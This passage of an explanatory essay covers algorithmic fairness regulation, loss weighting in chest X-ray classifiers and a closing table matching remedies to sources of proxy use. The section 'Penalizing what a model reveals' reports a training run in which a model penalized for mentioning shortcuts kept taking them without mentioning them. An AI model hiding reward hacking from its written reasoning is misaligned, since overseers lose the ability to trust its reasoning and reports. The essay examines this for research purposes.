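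The rule works because beliefs about a group shift its members' estimates without changing their order. A stronger test result always raises the estimate, whether the employer thinks 20% or 60% of the group is qualified. The average therefore rises with the strength of the evidence, so a single cutoff on the score sets a single standard of evidence.

Deleting the group from the data doesn't achieve this. A program without access to the group also averages over the groups, but with weights that depend on the person's other features. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, 60% of A and 20% of B are qualified, and a postcode marker matches a worker's group 90% of the time. The table shows the estimated chance that an applicant with a signal of 0.6 is qualified.

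| Applicant | Program uses the group | Group deleted | Common identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, mostly A neighborhood | 69% | 66% | 48% |
| Group A, mostly B neighborhood | 69% | 32% | 48% |
| Group B, mostly A neighborhood | 27% | 66% | 48% |
| Group B, mostly B neighborhood | 27% | 32% | 48% |

If an employer in the Coate and Loury example had to follow this rule, its most profitable common threshold would be 0.6. The share of group A assigned to the demanding task would fall from 64.8% to 44.8%, and the share of group B would rise from 10.4% to 25.6%. Zhu proves that the gap narrows in this way whenever the rule replaces an unequal equilibrium in which employers accept some but not all of each group. At a threshold of 0.6, the benefit of becoming qualified is 0.48 for everyone, so 60% of each group becomes qualified. Employers can then lower the threshold to 0.4.

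Once the groups are equally qualified, the rule no longer affects any decision, so a regulator can lift it and employers will continue as before. A quota can't guarantee this, because it equalizes how many people pass but leaves employers free to set different standards.

The theorem guarantees only equality between the groups. An outcome with 20% of each group qualified also satisfies the rule, and nothing in the theorem makes the better outcome more likely. In the example, if group A made up less than about 19% of workers, the common threshold would be so high that group A would fall to 20% too.

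Zhu argues that the rule still works to a significant extent when labels, samples or features are biased against a group. The rule requires a program that can report an estimate for the same person in either group. This is easy when group membership is a column in a table. With a language model, a regulator could edit a résumé to suggest each group in turn and average the answers, but other details in the text might still reveal the original group. The rule would be harder to apply to an agent that turns images directly into moves and reports no probabilities.

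### Inspecting the data as well as the decisions

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, also separate prediction from decision. They first consider a government agency that does its own hiring and wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group. They prove that this goal should change the agency's decision rule but not how it trains its prediction program. The agency should give the program every useful feature, including group membership, and then set a lower hiring threshold for the disadvantaged group.

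The same holds if the data are biased, as long as the agency knows roughly how. In the earlier example of supervisors who rate everyone in group B too low by 4 points, the agency can train its program on the ratings and add 4 points to the predictions for group B. It should discard the data only if it believes the ratings contain no information about productivity.

This is a strong argument against making a program less accurate for the sake of fairness, but it has practical limits. The agency must know the size of the bias, which it can't learn from the ratings alone. In this model, people's productivity doesn't depend on how the agency judges them, so lowering the cutoff can't affect their training, whereas in Coate and Loury's model it does. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also prohibits using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

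The second part of the paper concerns private firms, some of which dislike group B. The regulator doesn't know which firms these are, or which features predict productivity. It can only tell firms which features they may use. If it bans the use of group membership, a prejudiced firm has an incentive to use every other feature that helps identify the group, even those it knows don't predict productivity. Allowing more features therefore helps honest firms judge applicants, but it also helps prejudiced firms exclude group B.

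Suppose a firm's hiring program counts a postcode against applicants. A regulator who sees only this rule can't tell whether the postcode predicts productivity or merely identifies group B. Rambachan and colleagues show that disclosing the rule alone leaves the regulator with the same problem as before firms used programs. But if firms must also disclose their data and how they trained the program, the regulator can check what the postcode predicts. It can then allow only the useful features and ban group membership, so prejudiced firms make the same decisions as unprejudiced ones.

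Discrimination disappears completely in this model, but that result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. One is that group membership predicts nothing more about productivity once an employer knows an applicant's other relevant features. This excludes Phelps's employer, who gains accuracy by using the group, so the remedy addresses taste-based discrimination. The model also assumes that the regulator learns the true relation between features and productivity, while real data are limited and may contain biased labels.

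Inspection would reveal less about a learned goal. An auditor with access to the training mazes could see that every door was red and recognize the risk. But the auditor couldn't tell from the data or the scores which goal the agent had learned, and would still need to test it in a maze where the possible goals would lead to different behavior.

### Choosing and learning in a trained model

Autor and colleagues found in 2025 that penalizing a model's errors during training in proportion to how bad the user considers them can produce a worse model by the user's own standard. Designers often weight errors this way. For example, if a doctor considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm, designers might penalize the model 99 times as heavily for missing one.

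They compared two methods. In the first, the 99-to-1 weights were part of the training score. In the second, they trained the model without the weights, so that it learned to report ordinary probabilities, and then adjusted its reports to reflect the doctor's priorities. With only two possible diagnoses, the adjustment turns a probability q into

$$p=\frac{99\,q}{99\,q+(1-q)}$$

A 1% chance of pneumonia becomes 50%, a 10% chance becomes 92%, and a 90% chance becomes 99.9%. Both methods were tested on chest X-rays and on ordinary photographs, each time with extra weight on one diagnosis or object. The losses are averages over five training runs, measured with the 99-to-1 weights, and lower is better.

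| Class with extra weight | Weights used in training | Plain training, adjusted later |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 |

The second method was better in every case. The final diagnoses improved less than the probabilities, getting better for pneumonia and collapsed lungs but hardly changing for the other two conditions.

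Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two tasks that training rewards at the same time, learning to tell X-rays apart and choosing what to report given what has been learned. The weights give the model the right incentive for choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn. With weights of 99 to 1, the best report is already above 90% for any patient with at least a 10% chance of pneumonia, so learning more about such a patient often barely changes the report.

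For example, suppose a model assigns every patient in a group a 50% chance of pneumonia. It could learn features that split the group into equal halves with chances of 10% and 90%. This would cut its ordinary loss on these patients by 53%, but its weighted loss by only 31%. In the extreme case where only missed pneumonia counts, the model can minimize its loss by predicting pneumonia for everyone, without using the X-rays. Similarly, Coate and Loury's workers have no incentive to become qualified when the threshold is so low that everyone passes.

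The weights would not harm a model that could learn everything in the data, because its designers could obtain the right reports with or without them. But real training improves a model in small steps that follow the slope of the loss, and the weights flatten this slope over much of the range of probabilities. They make it steeper at some extreme probabilities, so they might help in tasks where the early stages of learning are very easy.

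The later adjustment is essential, because plain training without it did significantly worse than training with the weights. Designers who can't adjust a model's outputs may therefore still be right to use the weights. The experiments covered only classification and did not measure which features the models relied on, so it remains a conjecture that a weaker incentive to learn leaves a model more dependent on easy proxies.

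The X-ray result supports the same division of labor as Rambachan and colleagues' theorem, but for a different reason. Training for anything except accuracy discards useful information in the theorem, and in the X-ray experiments it also makes the model learn less.

### Penalizing what a model reveals

An AI agent often has no separate prediction that its designers could adjust, so they try to discourage bad behaviour with penalties during training. The effect depends on what triggers the penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

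A model penalised for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut still raises the rest of the training score, omitting it from the reasoning earns more reward than giving it up. A prejudiced firm has a similar incentive when a regulator bans the use of group membership but can't check the other features the firm uses. In both cases, the penalty applies to the visible sign of the behaviour and doesn't remove the gain from it.

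The penalty also makes a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence, which designers need. If the reasoning shows fewer shortcuts, the model may be taking fewer, or it may be leaving them out of the reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A penalty based on the finished work would avoid this problem, but only for shortcuts that a check of the work can detect.

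### Which remedy fits which source

The right remedy depends on why the optimizer uses the proxy. For example, Komiyama and Noda's case for temporary affirmative action applies when employers lack data about a group, but a permanent taste for discrimination would outlast any temporary policy. The table's last column gives the main way each remedy can fail.

| Source of proxy use | Remedy that addresses it | Main limit |
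|---|---|---|
| The direct signal is noisy | A better test, with retraining if a program makes the estimates | Group differences still matter until the test is perfect |
| A false belief survives for lack of evidence | Accurate information, or temporary rewards for exploration | Someone must pay for the early mistakes |
| A belief about a group makes itself true | A common standard, or a moderate target with a training subsidy | Employers and workers may settle on a bad outcome for everyone |
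| The employer dislikes the group | Liability, or inspection of its data, training and decisions | Regulators must be able to tell useful features from substitutes for the group |
| The label differs from the target | A better label, or a correction after training | Designers must know how the label is wrong |
| The training score weakens the incentive to learn | Plain training, with priorities applied afterwards | The system needs a separate prediction to adjust |
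| The proxy and the target coincide in training | Distinguishing cases, which minimax regret training can help to find | The reward must be correct in those cases |
| A shortcut raises the training score | A score that the shortcut doesn't raise | Penalties on visible signs can hide the shortcut |
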